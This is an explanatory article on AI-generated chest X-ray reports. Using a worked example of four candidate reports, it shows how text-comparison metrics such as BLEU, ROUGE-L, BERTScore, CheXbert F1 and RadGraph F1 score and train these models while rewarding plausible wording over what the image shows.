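# Radiology report metrics and training rewards that favour plausible wording over what the image shows

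## How reports are generated, scored and trained

A radiology report is a radiologist's written account of a medical image, addressed to the doctor who requested it. Since the late 2010s, researchers have built AI systems that draft these reports from the image, mostly for chest X-rays. *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers, 82 of which dealt with chest X-rays. Because radiologists' time is expensive, developers usually judge the quality of a draft (the candidate report) with a program that compares it with what a radiologist wrote about the same imaging study (the reference report). The program computes a score from the two texts and does not use the image.

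### What a report contains

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* suggests that a report start with the patient's details and the relevant clinical information. The body of the report comes next, and its findings section describes what the image shows and compares it with any earlier studies. Unless the report is brief, the radiologist then gives a conclusion, called the impression, with a specific diagnosis when possible. Most of the systems discussed here write the findings section, and some also write the impression.

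Much of a findings section reports what is absent. "No pneumothorax" (no air between the lung and the chest wall) is a pertinent negative, a statement that a relevant abnormality is absent, which lets the referring doctor know that someone checked for it. *Deep Learning Approach for Negation and Speculation Detection* counted the words in 6,000 radiology reports of all kinds and found that 15% belonged to negative or speculative statements unrelated to any abnormal finding. How many pertinent negatives a report should include is a matter of custom. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports* (Farmer, Bourne and colleagues, 2020) compared six professional guidelines and found that only three recommended reporting normal findings.

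Most of the reports in this literature come from two public collections. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of patients seen in the emergency department of a Boston hospital, with the reports radiologists dictated in routine care (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*). IU-Xray has 7,470 images and just under 4,000 reports from two hospital systems in Indiana, according to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*.

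Much of the wording in such collections is repeated. Radiologists lean on templates, especially for normal findings, as *Show, Describe and Conclude* (2020) observes, and the American College of Radiology accepts computer-generated templates. In the MIMIC-CXR training set, *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) found 14,596 reports, 11.9% of the total, with duplicated findings text. In an extreme case, *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a training set in which one normal report occurs 60,935 times. A second report, identical except that it lacks an opening line about the provisional diagnosis, occurs another 56,114 times. Sentences about abnormalities, by contrast, often occur just once, as *Addressing Data Bias Problems for Chest X-ray Image Report Generation* (2019) notes. In IU-Xray, 6,290 of the 8,022 distinct sentences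 occur fewer than three times. Models therefore tend to have the fewest examples to learn from for the findings that matter most to the patient.

### How a model writes a report

The systems in question are vision-language models, that is, language models that accept an image as part of their input. An image encoder turns the X-ray into a sequence of numerical vectors. A small connecting network maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for words, and the language model then produces the report one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The probability of a whole report is a product over its tokens:

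p(report | image) = ∏ᵢ p(tokenᵢ | image, instruction, tokens before i)

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an image and its reference report, then adjusts the model to make each next token of the report more probable. It minimises the sum of −log p over those tokens, where p is the probability the model assigns to each one. Suppose the reference reads "Small left pleural effusion" (a little fluid around the left lung). If the model splits its probability evenly between "left" and "right", the loss at that word is 0.69. The loss is also 0.69 if it splits its probability evenly between "small" and "trace", a difference that hardly matters. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) describes the objective as "agnostic to the clinical utility of the generated report".

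Because reports are repetitive, a model can predict much of the text from the preceding words and only some of it from the image. After "No pleural effusion or", for example, the next word is almost certainly "pneumothorax", whatever the X-ray shows. *RadJEPA* (2026), which introduces an image encoder for chest X-rays, describes errors that this can lead to. Some of the reports generated with the encoder denied both pleural effusion and pneumothorax when the radiologist's report clearly described one of the two. The paper attributes these errors to correlations between findings in the training data, much of which came from MIMIC-CXR.

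### Plausible wording, agreement and image fidelity

The worked example throughout uses one short reference and four candidates. The last column assumes that the image shows exactly what the reference describes.

| Report | Text | Against the image |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Heart size is normal. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | True |
| Candidate A (correct paraphrase) | Cardiac silhouette is within normal limits. Trace fluid at the left costophrenic angle. No pneumothorax. | True |
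| Candidate B (wrong side) | Heart size is normal. Small right pleural effusion. No pneumothorax. | Effusion on the wrong side |
| Candidate C (normal template) | Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. | Effusion denied |
| Candidate D (invented finding) | Heart size is normal. Small left pleural effusion. Bibasilar atelectasis. No pneumothorax. | No atelectasis (partial collapse of lung tissue) present |

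All of these candidates have plausible wording, in that a radiologist could have written any of them. Agreement with the reference is a separate property, and its degree depends on whether one compares words or content. Image fidelity is a third property, the degree to which the statements are true of the image. Candidate A is entirely true but shares only five of its fifteen words with the reference. Candidate B shares nine of its ten words but puts the fluid in the wrong half of the chest. Candidate C is a template for a normal study, which a model could write for every patient without an image. A report can also be true, or share the reference's words, without being plausible. "Fluid left, not much, heart fine, no air leak" is true of this patient, but nobody would sign it. The reference's own ten words in scrambled order would all match the reference but mean nothing.

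These verdicts change if the reference is wrong. Suppose the radiologist dictated "left" but the effusion was on the right. An exact copy of the reference would then agree with it perfectly but contain a false statement, and Candidate B would be the faithful report. Or suppose the image does show atelectasis at both lung bases and the radiologist didn't mention it. Candidate D would then be true and more complete than the reference. The atelectasis would still be an unsupported finding, meaning an abnormality that the candidate asserts and the reference does not contain, and comparing the texts cannot distinguish a real finding that the radiologist omitted from an invented one.

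Omissions of this kind are common, though their exact rate is hard to establish. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), radiologists re-examined X-rays from CheXpert, another public collection, for three findings. The original reports failed to mention cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in 43.8% of cases, the highest rate of the three. That figure probably overstates the number of mistakes, because the study treated a finding as present if either of two radiologists marked it as even probably there, and some of those hearts must have been borderline. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Information Disparities across Modalities in Mortality Prediction*, had a radiologist review 40 pairs of X-ray and report from intensive-care patients. The radiologist found effusions, atelectasis, emphysema and breathing tubes that were visible but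 unreported. The reports had covered many of the lung findings only as "stable findings", which is reasonable from a doctor who has seen an earlier film and is answering a particular question.

Reports also leave out normal findings. *SemEnrich* (2026) adds missing normal statements to training reports. On MIMIC-CXR, it inserted a normal heart size into 22.0% of them and "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" into 19.6%. A model trained on the fuller reports has lower word overlap with terse references, which *SemEnrich* attributes to "the metric penalising completeness rather than a genuine error". Similarly, the annotation rules in *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) don't count a report as discrepant just because it mentions fewer findings, since some radiologists routinely leave out normal ones.

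Reference reports also contain things that the image cannot show. Radiologists at the Boston hospital had the patient's earlier studies and a summary of the medical condition, and words like "again" or "decreased" describe a change that no single X-ray can show. Some researchers remove such phrases before training, which helps the model, but Wang and colleagues object that the edited reports no longer reflect clinical practice. For these reasons, *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) calls a mismatch between two reports "automated report-label discordance" rather than a hallucination.

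### What the scores are for

BLEU and ROUGE count the words that a generated report shares with a reference report, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words. CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1 compare findings that a program extracts from each report. GREEN uses a language model to list the generated report's errors, and RadCliQ is a weighted blend of several other scores.

The most visible use of report scores is to rank systems. The public leaderboard *ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 models on eight scores and used RadCliQ by default for the overall ranking.

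Developers also use scores to choose which of the versions saved during training, called checkpoints, to keep. They pick the one that does best on a validation set. In *REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026), the validation score is an average of several text-similarity scores and a weighted RadGraph F1. At fixed intervals, the method discards the current model and resumes training from the best checkpoint so far, so the choice of checkpoint also affects later training.

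Researchers can also use a score to build preference pairs, which are two reports on the same image with one marked as better. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model write four reports for each training image, scored each against the reference with GREEN or BERTScore, and kept the highest and the lowest. They describe this labelling as "factually grounded" because a radiologist wrote the reference, but labels based on the reference also miss whatever the radiologist left out.

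Lastly, the score can be used as the reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. Guo and colleagues use BLEU-4 for this, and Gundersen and colleagues use RadCliQ with its sign reversed, since a lower RadCliQ score is better.

### Training on a score

In reinforcement learning the model no longer has to reproduce the reference token by token. It writes complete reports, a program assigns each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded reports more probable. Earlier work on X-ray reports sampled a single report per image, which gave noisy updates. The method now in wide use, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several and grades them against one another. If report i in a group has reward Rᵢ, its advantage is

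Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes reports with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Gundersen and colleagues trained for 300 steps, each with 512 image prompts and eight sampled reports per image. This produced about 1.2 million reports, which is why radiologists didn't score them.

Suppose the four candidates of the worked example were one such group, and the reward were the share of a candidate's words that also occur in the reference. The rewards would be 0.33 for A, 0.90 for B, 0.89 for C and 0.83 for D, with a mean of 0.74. Candidate A would get an advantage of about −1.7, and the other three would get positive advantages. Training would therefore make A, the only correct report in the group, less likely. This reward is cruder than any in use, but GRPO calculates advantages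 the same way for every reward and does not correct the score's mistakes. It can also reinforce only what the model writes, so if all eight samples deny the effusion, there is no sample reporting it to reinforce.

Left alone, a model may drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual safeguard is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a fixed copy, normally the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

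average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty; Gundersen and colleagues set it to 0.01. Guo and colleagues picture the starting model as an anchor, the current one as a ball, and the penalty as an elastic string between them. They argue that any fixed β is a poor compromise, because it either stifles useful exploration or fails to stop harmful updates, so their method loosens the string for reports with above-average rewards and tightens it for the rest. Since the starting model learned from radiologists' prose, the penalty mainly protects plausible wording. It offers no protection against a wrong side or a denied effusion if the starting model already found those easy to write.

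Preference optimization reaches a similar end without sampling new reports during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the stored pairs and minimises

−log σ( β log [p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)] − β log [p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)] )

where p is the current model's probability for a report given the image, p₀ is the starting model's, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen report gains probability, relative to the starting model, over the rejected one. The rejected report matters here because supervised fine-tuning has no equivalent of it. Hein and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on good answers made bad answers more probable as well.

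DPO uses only the order of the two reports, so a pair with nearly equal scores counts as much as a pair with very different ones. *CheXalign* discarded an image only when all four of its reports had the same score. For the first of its two models, this happened with 1.6% of images under GREEN and 0.04% under BERTScore. Hein and colleagues also tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which doesn't need pairs. It needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each report, so each pair provides two training examples.

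## Word-overlap scores: BLEU and ROUGE

Researchers at IBM developed BLEU to judge machine translation, and Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to judge automatic summaries. People working on radiology reports later adopted both. Of the 100 papers from 2021 to 2024 that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 90 used BLEU and 81 used ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on words that appear in the same order in the generated and reference reports. Only 40 checked whether the two reports named the same findings.

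### How BLEU works

The premise of BLEU is that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to a professional's. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, measure closeness with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n, the precision is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = matching n-grams in the candidate / all n-grams in the candidate

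An n-gram can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without this limit, called clipping, a candidate consisting of "pneumothorax" ten times over would have a p₁ of 1 against the example reference. With it, p₁ is 0.1. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the precisions up to some length N and multiplies it by a brevity penalty (BP):

BLEU-N = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

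Here c is the number of words in the candidate and r is the number in the reference. With precision alone, the four-word report "Heart size is normal" would get a perfect score, since all of its words and word pairs occur in the example reference. The brevity penalty lowers its score to 0.22. Candidates that are too long need no such penalty, because the extra words already lower the precision.

Papineni and colleagues set N to 4 and added up the counts over a whole test set before dividing. Radiology papers usually give BLEU-1 to BLEU-4. BLEU-2 is the easiest to work by hand, in lower case and without punctuation. Candidate B (wrong side) has ten words, and nine of them match. It has nine word pairs, of which "small right" and "right pleural" fail. Its length equals the reference's, so the penalty is 1, and

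BLEU-2 = √(9/10 × 7/9) = √0.70 = 0.84

Candidate C (normal template) is one word shorter than the reference, so its brevity penalty is exp(1 − 10/9), or 0.89. Eight of its nine words and four of its eight word pairs match, which gives a BLEU-2 of 0.60. In Candidate A (correct paraphrase), five of fifteen words match but only one of fourteen pairs does ("no pneumothorax"), so its BLEU-2 is 0.15. Candidate A shares no run of three words with the reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero, so its BLEU-4 is zero unless the software smooths the counts. Pooling counts over a test set removes one such zero, but the zero remains when BLEU-4 is used as a reward for individual reports.

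### How ROUGE-L works

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the recall R is L divided by the length of the reference, and the precision P is L divided by the length of the candidate. The score combines them:

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

With β at 1, this is the ordinary F1 score, which gives precision and recall equal weight. Image-captioning code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software, sets β to 1.2, which gives recall slightly more weight. This raises Candidate A's score only from 0.40 to 0.41, but different choices of β are one reason two papers can report different values for the same text.

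For Candidate C, the longest common subsequence is "heart size is normal pleural effusion pneumothorax", which has seven words. It omits "no" because that word comes before "pleural effusion" in the candidate and after it in the reference. ROUGE-L therefore gives Candidate C credit for the words "pleural effusion", although the candidate reports no effusion.

| Candidate | Words matched | Word pairs matched | Brevity penalty | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L (β = 1) |
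|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 5 of 15 | 1 of 14 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| B (wrong side) | 9 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| C (normal template) | 8 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| D (invented finding) | 10 of 12 | 8 of 11 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Candidate A, the only correct report, ranks last on both scores. Candidate D ranks first on ROUGE-L because it contains the entire reference, so its recall is perfect and its two invented words lower only its precision.

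### Why a wrong word costs so little

Suppose a candidate copies an n-word reference exactly, except for one word somewhere in the middle. It loses one matching word and the two pairs that contained it. Its BLEU-2 is therefore

√((n − 1)/n × (n − 3)/(n − 1)) = √(1 − 3/n)

This gives 0.84 for the ten-word reference, which is Candidate B's score, and 0.97 for a fifty-word report. The formula doesn't depend on which word changed. Writing "large" for "small" gives 0.84 in the example, and so does writing "large pneumothorax" for "no pneumothorax", an error that could lead to a healthy patient getting a chest drain. Deleting the "no" also gives 0.84, to two decimals. Replacing "small" with "tiny", which no referring doctor would notice, lowers the score exactly as much as naming the wrong side.

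Sentences that appear in most reports have the opposite effect. Six of the reference's ten words belong to "Heart size is normal" and "No pneumothorax". A candidate with just those two sentences gets a BLEU-2 of 0.46, although it doesn't mention the pleura. The effect is larger in longer reports. If a fifty-word reference has forty words of stock phrases and ten words in the middle that describe the abnormality, a candidate that copies the forty and gets all ten of the others wrong still scores 0.79.

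Stock phrases are also the easiest part of a report to learn because they recur so often in the training data. Wang and colleagues warn that a model can reach notable BLEU scores by always producing the most common sentences. One remedy is CIDEr, a score from image captioning that 41 of their 100 papers used. It gives an n-gram less weight the more reports it occurs in. This should help with rare findings but do little for words like "left" or "no", which occur in many reports.

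A large comparison fits this account but doesn't prove it. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved*, tested 24 models on 10,000 studies from 67 American sites. MoERad-IU had the highest BLEU-2 both over all studies (0.227) and over the normal ones (0.353). On abnormal studies it ranked 13th by FineRadScore, which uses a language model to check a report line by line and weighs how serious the errors are. Some of the increase in BLEU on normal studies must reflect better reports, because the models also made far fewer serious errors on them. Overlap in stock phrases would also raise the scores, and the figures can't separate the two causes.

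### BERTScore

Exact matching treats "trace fluid" and "small effusion" as having nothing in common. BERTScore tries to fix this by comparing meanings, or at least a numerical stand-in for them. A pretrained language model such as BERT turns each token of both reports into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. Each candidate token then pairs with whichever reference token has the most similar vector, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two. For a candidate of n tokens,

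precision = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(candidate tokenᵢ, reference tokenⱼ)

Recall does the same from the reference's side, and BERTScore usually means the F1 of the two.

Candidate A should do better on BERTScore than on BLEU, since "fluid" can now pair with a similar word. But Candidate B benefits too. Words that occur in the same contexts tend to get similar vectors, and "left" and "right" occur in much the same contexts in chest X-ray reports. The other nine words of Candidate B pair with identical words in the reference. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software package that collects the scores used for radiology text, credits BERTScore with handling variation in wording better than n-gram counts do. It still lists BERTScore among the scores that do poorly on radiology reports, because of problems with paraphrase and clinical correctness.

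BERTScore is also hard to compare between papers. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier studies used different language models, took the vectors from different numbers of layers, and sometimes rescaled the result. Raw scores tend to bunch near the top of the range, so rescaling spreads them out with the formula (raw − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of unrelated sentences. If b is 0.80, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.50. The order of the candidates stays the same, but a reader who doesn't know whether the scores were rescaled can't tell whether 0.50 is poor or ordinary.

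### Rephrased reports and injected errors

The worked example is invented and ten words long. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) used real reports to measure the same two things, how much a score changes when only the style changes and how much it changes when the facts do. The data came from CT-RATE, a public collection of 50,188 chest computed tomography (CT) scans with their reports. CT scans are three-dimensional, and their reports are longer and denser than X-ray reports. The researchers trained seven report-writing models, which combined one image encoder with various language models, and tested eight scores.

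For the style test, Sharma and colleagues compared scores before and after a separate language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, rephrased the seven models' reports. It was instructed to keep the clinical content. The general text scores (BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR, which also accepts synonyms) all fell for every model, by between 1.16% and 48.82%, so at the upper end about half the score had come from phrasing. A model trained on CT-RATE learns how the radiologists who wrote its reports phrase things, and rephrasing removes that advantage.

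Not all scores designed for clinical content were steadier than the word-overlap scores. Changes in RadGraph F1 ranged from −42.29% to +68.95%, while GREEN was one of the two most stable scores.

For the error test, the same language model inserted one, two or multiple factual errors into the radiologists' reports, mostly by swapping left and right or reversing a negation. The baseline was the unaltered report scored against itself. The table shows how far three of the scores fell.

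| Score | One error | Two errors | Multiple errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore | – | – | 0.02 |

Of the eight scores, GREEN and RadGraph F1 were the most sensitive and BERTScore the least, with BLEU and ROUGE in between. A single error did not change any score much. This is expected for BLEU, because one wrong word in a 200-word report should lower BLEU-2 by less than 0.01.

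The size of BERTScore's 0.02 drop depends on the scale. If it is a raw value and the baseline is 0.80, the drop would be 0.10 after rescaling, still well below the other two. The two tests also use different units. The style test reports percentage drops from scores that may already have been low, while the error test reports absolute drops from a perfect match. For example, a 48.82% fall from a BLEU of 0.20 is only about 0.10. These numbers therefore don't show that style lowers a given score 20 times as much as error.

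One weakness of the study, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody independently validated the language model's edits. Some rephrased reports may have lost a finding, in which case a lower score was correct, and some of the injected errors may not have been errors. The main result for BERTScore would hold even if a fair number of the edits were flawed. The score dropped by only 0.02 for multiple errors, which is too little to distinguish well between a report with several mistakes and one with none.

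### Present use, and the case for word overlap

Word-overlap scores are still reported but are no longer the main way to rank models. Zhang and colleagues' *ReXrank* leaderboard reports BLEU-2 and BERTScore beside six other scores and leaves out ROUGE. Its default ranking score, RadCliQ, is calculated partly from BLEU and BERTScore, so shared wording still affects which model comes first. The 2025 comparison of 24 models reports the same eight scores but orders the models by FineRadScore.

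There are decent reasons to keep these scores. Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU because human judging was too slow and expensive for developers who wanted to test a change quickly. Human judgments were also hard to repeat because rating committees change, and the team doubted that a 4 on one committee's five-point scale meant the same as a 6 on another's seven-point scale. A reference translation only has to be paid for once, and each evaluation then takes seconds. The same is true in radiology, where hospitals have already paid for the reference reports.

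BLEU also worked well for translation, its original purpose. In a Chinese–English test, 20 people rated translations of 50 sentences by three systems and two human translators. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the judges who spoke only English and 0.96 for the bilingual ones. But these figures compare the overall results of five translators, and a score can rank translators correctly while missing a wrong word in a particular sentence. BLEU also allows several references, so that a translator who chooses a different but valid word can match one of them. Candidate A would score 1 if a second reference used its wording, but an X-ray study normally has only one report.

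The newer alternatives also have drawbacks. Xu and colleagues note that BLEU and ROUGE need no medical model and no annotation, while scores based on GPT models are expensive to run, can give inconsistent output, and raise privacy concerns when the reports come from real patients. Two laboratories that split and count words the same way will get the same BLEU score from the same reports, even years apart.

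Finally, word-overlap metrics give incoherent text low scores. If the example reference is reversed to read "pneumothorax no effusion pleural left small normal is size heart", all ten words still match, but none of the adjacent pairs do, so BLEU-2 is zero and ROUGE-L is 0.10. Papineni and colleagues found that short n-grams followed human ratings of adequacy (whether the content was right) more closely, while long ones followed ratings of fluency. However, the metrics penalise any unfamiliar wording, even when it is accurate. "Fluid left, not much, heart fine, no air leak" is true of the example patient, but its BLEU-2 is also zero.

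## Scores on extracted content: CheXbert labels and RadGraph entities

BLEU and ROUGE count matching words, so they give "left", "no" and "the" the same weight. CheXbert F1 and RadGraph F1 instead use a program to extract the clinical content of each report, as a list of labels for CheXbert and a graph for RadGraph, and then compare the two extracts. The score depends much less on wording as a result, but it is limited by how well the program extracts the content.

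### How CheXbert labels a report

CheXbert is a text classifier that Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) built to label large collections of chest X-ray reports, mainly so that other researchers could train image models on the labels. A BERT language model encodes up to 512 tokens of a report as a single vector. Fourteen small classifiers each use that vector to choose a class for one observation.

Twelve of the observations are abnormalities: enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened heart region), cardiomegaly, lung opacity, lung lesion, edema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis, pneumothorax, pleural effusion, other pleural disease, and fracture. The thirteenth is support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. Each of these 13 can be classed as positive, negative, uncertain, or blank, where blank means the report doesn't mention it. The last label, No Finding, can only be positive or blank.

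Smit and colleagues first trained CheXbert on 190,460 reports to reproduce the labels of the CheXpert labeller, an older program of hand-written rules. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 reports labelled by radiologists, together with copies machine-translated into German and back to vary the wording. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, with one radiologist's labels as the standard, CheXbert had an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a second radiologist. Some of the gain came from handling awkward phrasing better. For example, the rules labelled "heart size is slightly larger but still within normal range" as positive for cardiomegaly, while CheXbert correctly labelled it negative.

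For the worked example, a labeller that made no mistakes would produce the following. All the labels not shown are blank.

| Report | Cardiomegaly | Pleural effusion | Pneumothorax | Atelectasis | No Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | negative | positive | negative | blank | blank |
| A (correct paraphrase) | negative | positive | negative | blank | blank |
| B (wrong side) | negative | positive | negative | blank | blank |
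| C (normal template) | negative | negative | negative | blank | positive |
| D (invented finding) | negative | positive | negative | positive | blank |

### From labels to F1

CheXbert F1 usually reduces the four classes to two. Positive counts as present, while negative and blank both count as absent. Uncertain has to go on one side or the other, which is one of several choices that can change the result. A true positive (TP) is a label present in both reports, a false positive (FP) is present only in the candidate, and a false negative (FN) is present only in the reference. Then

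precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Candidates A and B both have an F1 of 1. Candidate D has perfect recall, but the atelectasis halves its precision, so its F1 is 0.67. Candidate C misses the effusion and has a false positive for No Finding, so it scores 0.

CheXbert F1 ranks two of the four candidates much better than word overlap does. BLEU-2 ranked the normal template well above the correct paraphrase, and CheXbert F1 reverses that order. But the wrong-side report now gets a perfect score.

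Merging negative with blank also means that pertinent negatives don't affect the score. A candidate consisting only of "Pleural effusion" would score 1 against the example reference. So would a candidate that left out the pneumothorax sentence, even if the X-ray was taken to rule out a pneumothorax.

A single report has few positive labels, and a normal report may have none if a shorter label list omits "No Finding", which leaves F1 undefined. Researchers therefore usually calculate F1 over a whole test set, as either micro or macro F1. Micro F1 adds up the true positives, false positives and false negatives for all labels before applying the formula. Macro F1 applies the formula to each label separately and averages the results.

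Suppose a test set has 100 reports with an effusion and five with a fracture. A model correctly reports 80 of the effusions, wrongly reports one in 20 other cases, and never mentions a fracture. Its F1 is 0.80 for effusion and 0 for fracture. Macro F1 is 0.40, but micro F1 is 0.78 because missing all five fractures barely lowers it.

One weakness of macro F1 is that it weights all labels equally, including those CheXbert extracts poorly. In the test by Smit and colleagues, CheXbert's F1 was 0.940 for atelectasis and 0.919 for pleural effusion, but only 0.664 for lung lesion and 0.534 for other pleural disease. Other pleural disease was positive in 1.3% of the reports used for training, so a few labelling mistakes could noticeably change a model's macro F1.

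Papers also differ in which labels they score. The review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* notes that some use all 14 and others only atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion, and that the labeller and the type of average vary too. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022), reports from the same model scored 0.622 on the five labels and 0.560 on the full set.

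A related score, CheXbert vector similarity, which the *ReXrank* leaderboard lists as SembScore, is the cosine similarity of two vectors, one for each report. Descriptions of those vectors differ. In one version, they are the lists of labels, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. Candidate B scores 1, D scores 1/√2 (about 0.71), and C scores 0. In the other version, described by Xu and colleagues, the vectors are CheXbert's internal representations of the reports. Those might retain some information about "left" or "right", but CheXbert's training did not reward distinguishing them.

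### What 14 labels cannot express

Besides side, the labels leave out size, position and change over time. A trace of pleural fluid and an effusion that fills half the chest are both positive for pleural effusion. A breathing tube in the windpipe and one that has slipped into the right lung's airway are both positive for support devices. An effusion that has doubled since yesterday has the same label as one that has nearly gone.

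CheXbert has no labels for diseases outside its list. In the sample case that Zhang and colleagues use to illustrate *ReXrank*, a doctor wants to know whether a woman in her seventies with nausea, vomiting and abdominal pain has free air, which CheXbert does not label. Free air is gas that has escaped into the abdomen, often through a hole in the bowel, and it can need emergency surgery. Smit and colleagues point out that the labels may still reflect such a disease indirectly, since No Finding should be blank when a report describes some other disease. A candidate that called this X-ray normal would then have a false positive for No Finding. The five-label version leaves out No Finding, so it would not record this error.

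### How RadGraph turns a report into a graph

*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) was designed to keep more of this detail by representing a report as a network of entities and relations. An entity is a word or short phrase labelled as anatomy or as an observation that is definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. A relation is an arrow from one entity to another, and there are three kinds. "Located at" links an observation to a body part, "modify" links a word to the entity it qualifies, and "suggestive of" links an observation to another that the radiologist infers from it, as when an opacity suggests pneumonia.

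Radiologists marked up 500 MIMIC-CXR reports in this way, and Jain and colleagues trained a language model on them to do the same for new reports. For the example reference, a reasonable graph has eight entities and five relations:

```
size (anatomy) --modify--> heart (anatomy)
normal (present) --located at--> heart (anatomy)

small (present) --modify--> effusion (present)
effusion (present) --located at--> pleural (anatomy)
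left (anatomy) --modify--> pleural (anatomy)

pneumothorax (absent)
```

The word "no" isn't an entity, but it determines the type of "pneumothorax", which is absent rather than present. Filler words are left out, so "There is no pneumothorax" and "No pneumothorax is seen" should produce identical graphs. The radiologists marked 46.4% of the words in the reports used to develop the system as part of an entity.

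### The versions of RadGraph F1

RadGraph F1 compares the candidate's graph with the reference's. In the version that *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes, two entities match if they have the same text and type, and two relations match if they have the same type and their start and end entities match. The score is the average of the entity F1 and the relation F1.

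Delbrouck and colleagues defined three other versions, now usually known as simple, partial and complete. Each turns a graph into a set of items and calculates F1 between the two sets:

- In the simple version, an item is an entity's text and type.
- The partial version adds whether the entity has any relation.
- The complete version adds which relation it is and where it leads. An entity with several relations contributes several items, and an entity with none contributes just its text and type.

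The versions give different scores when a report combines the correct words in the wrong way. Suppose the reference is "Left effusion and right pneumothorax" and the candidate is "Right effusion and left pneumothorax". All four entities match and each observation has a location, so the simple and partial scores are both 1. The complete and averaged scores are 0.5 because both locations are wrong, while CheXbert F1 would be 1.

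RadGraph F1 scores depend on which version of the metric is used. Delbrouck and colleagues scored reports from a model trained only by supervised fine-tuning on MIMIC-CXR, and the same reports got 0.230 on the simple version, 0.202 on the partial and 0.153 on the complete. Papers that report "RadGraph F1" without naming the version are therefore hard to compare.

### Scoring the four candidates

Candidate B has "right" where the reference has "left". Seven of its eight entities and four of its five relations match the reference, which gives an average of (0.875 + 0.80)/2, or 0.84. Candidate D contains the whole reference graph plus two extra entities ("bibasilar" and "atelectasis") and the relation between them. Its recall is perfect, its entity F1 is 0.89 and its relation F1 is 0.91, so the average is 0.90.

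The table gives the results for all four. The graphs are drawn by hand, and a relation belongs to the entity where its arrow starts. The partial version gives the same values as the simple one here.

| Candidate | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1, averaged | RadGraph F1, simple | RadGraph F1, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct paraphrase) | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| B (wrong side) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
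| C (normal template) | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| D (invented finding) | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

RadGraph F1 ranks the four candidates in the same order as ROUGE-L, with the invented finding first and the correct paraphrase last. The extraction step removes filler and records negation, but the comparison still requires identical words, so "fluid" doesn't match "effusion" and "cardiac silhouette" doesn't match "heart size". Of Candidate A's nine entities, only "normal", "left" and "pneumothorax" occur in the reference. This strict matching probably explains some of the large swings in RadGraph F1 when Sharma and colleagues had CT reports rephrased.

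Unlike CheXbert F1, the score falls when the side is wrong, but only to an average of 0.84, the same as when "small" is changed to "tiny". Deleting the "no" before "pneumothorax" makes the report claim a pneumothorax that isn't there, yet it lowers the score less than that synonym does, to 0.94, because it changes the type of one entity and no relations.

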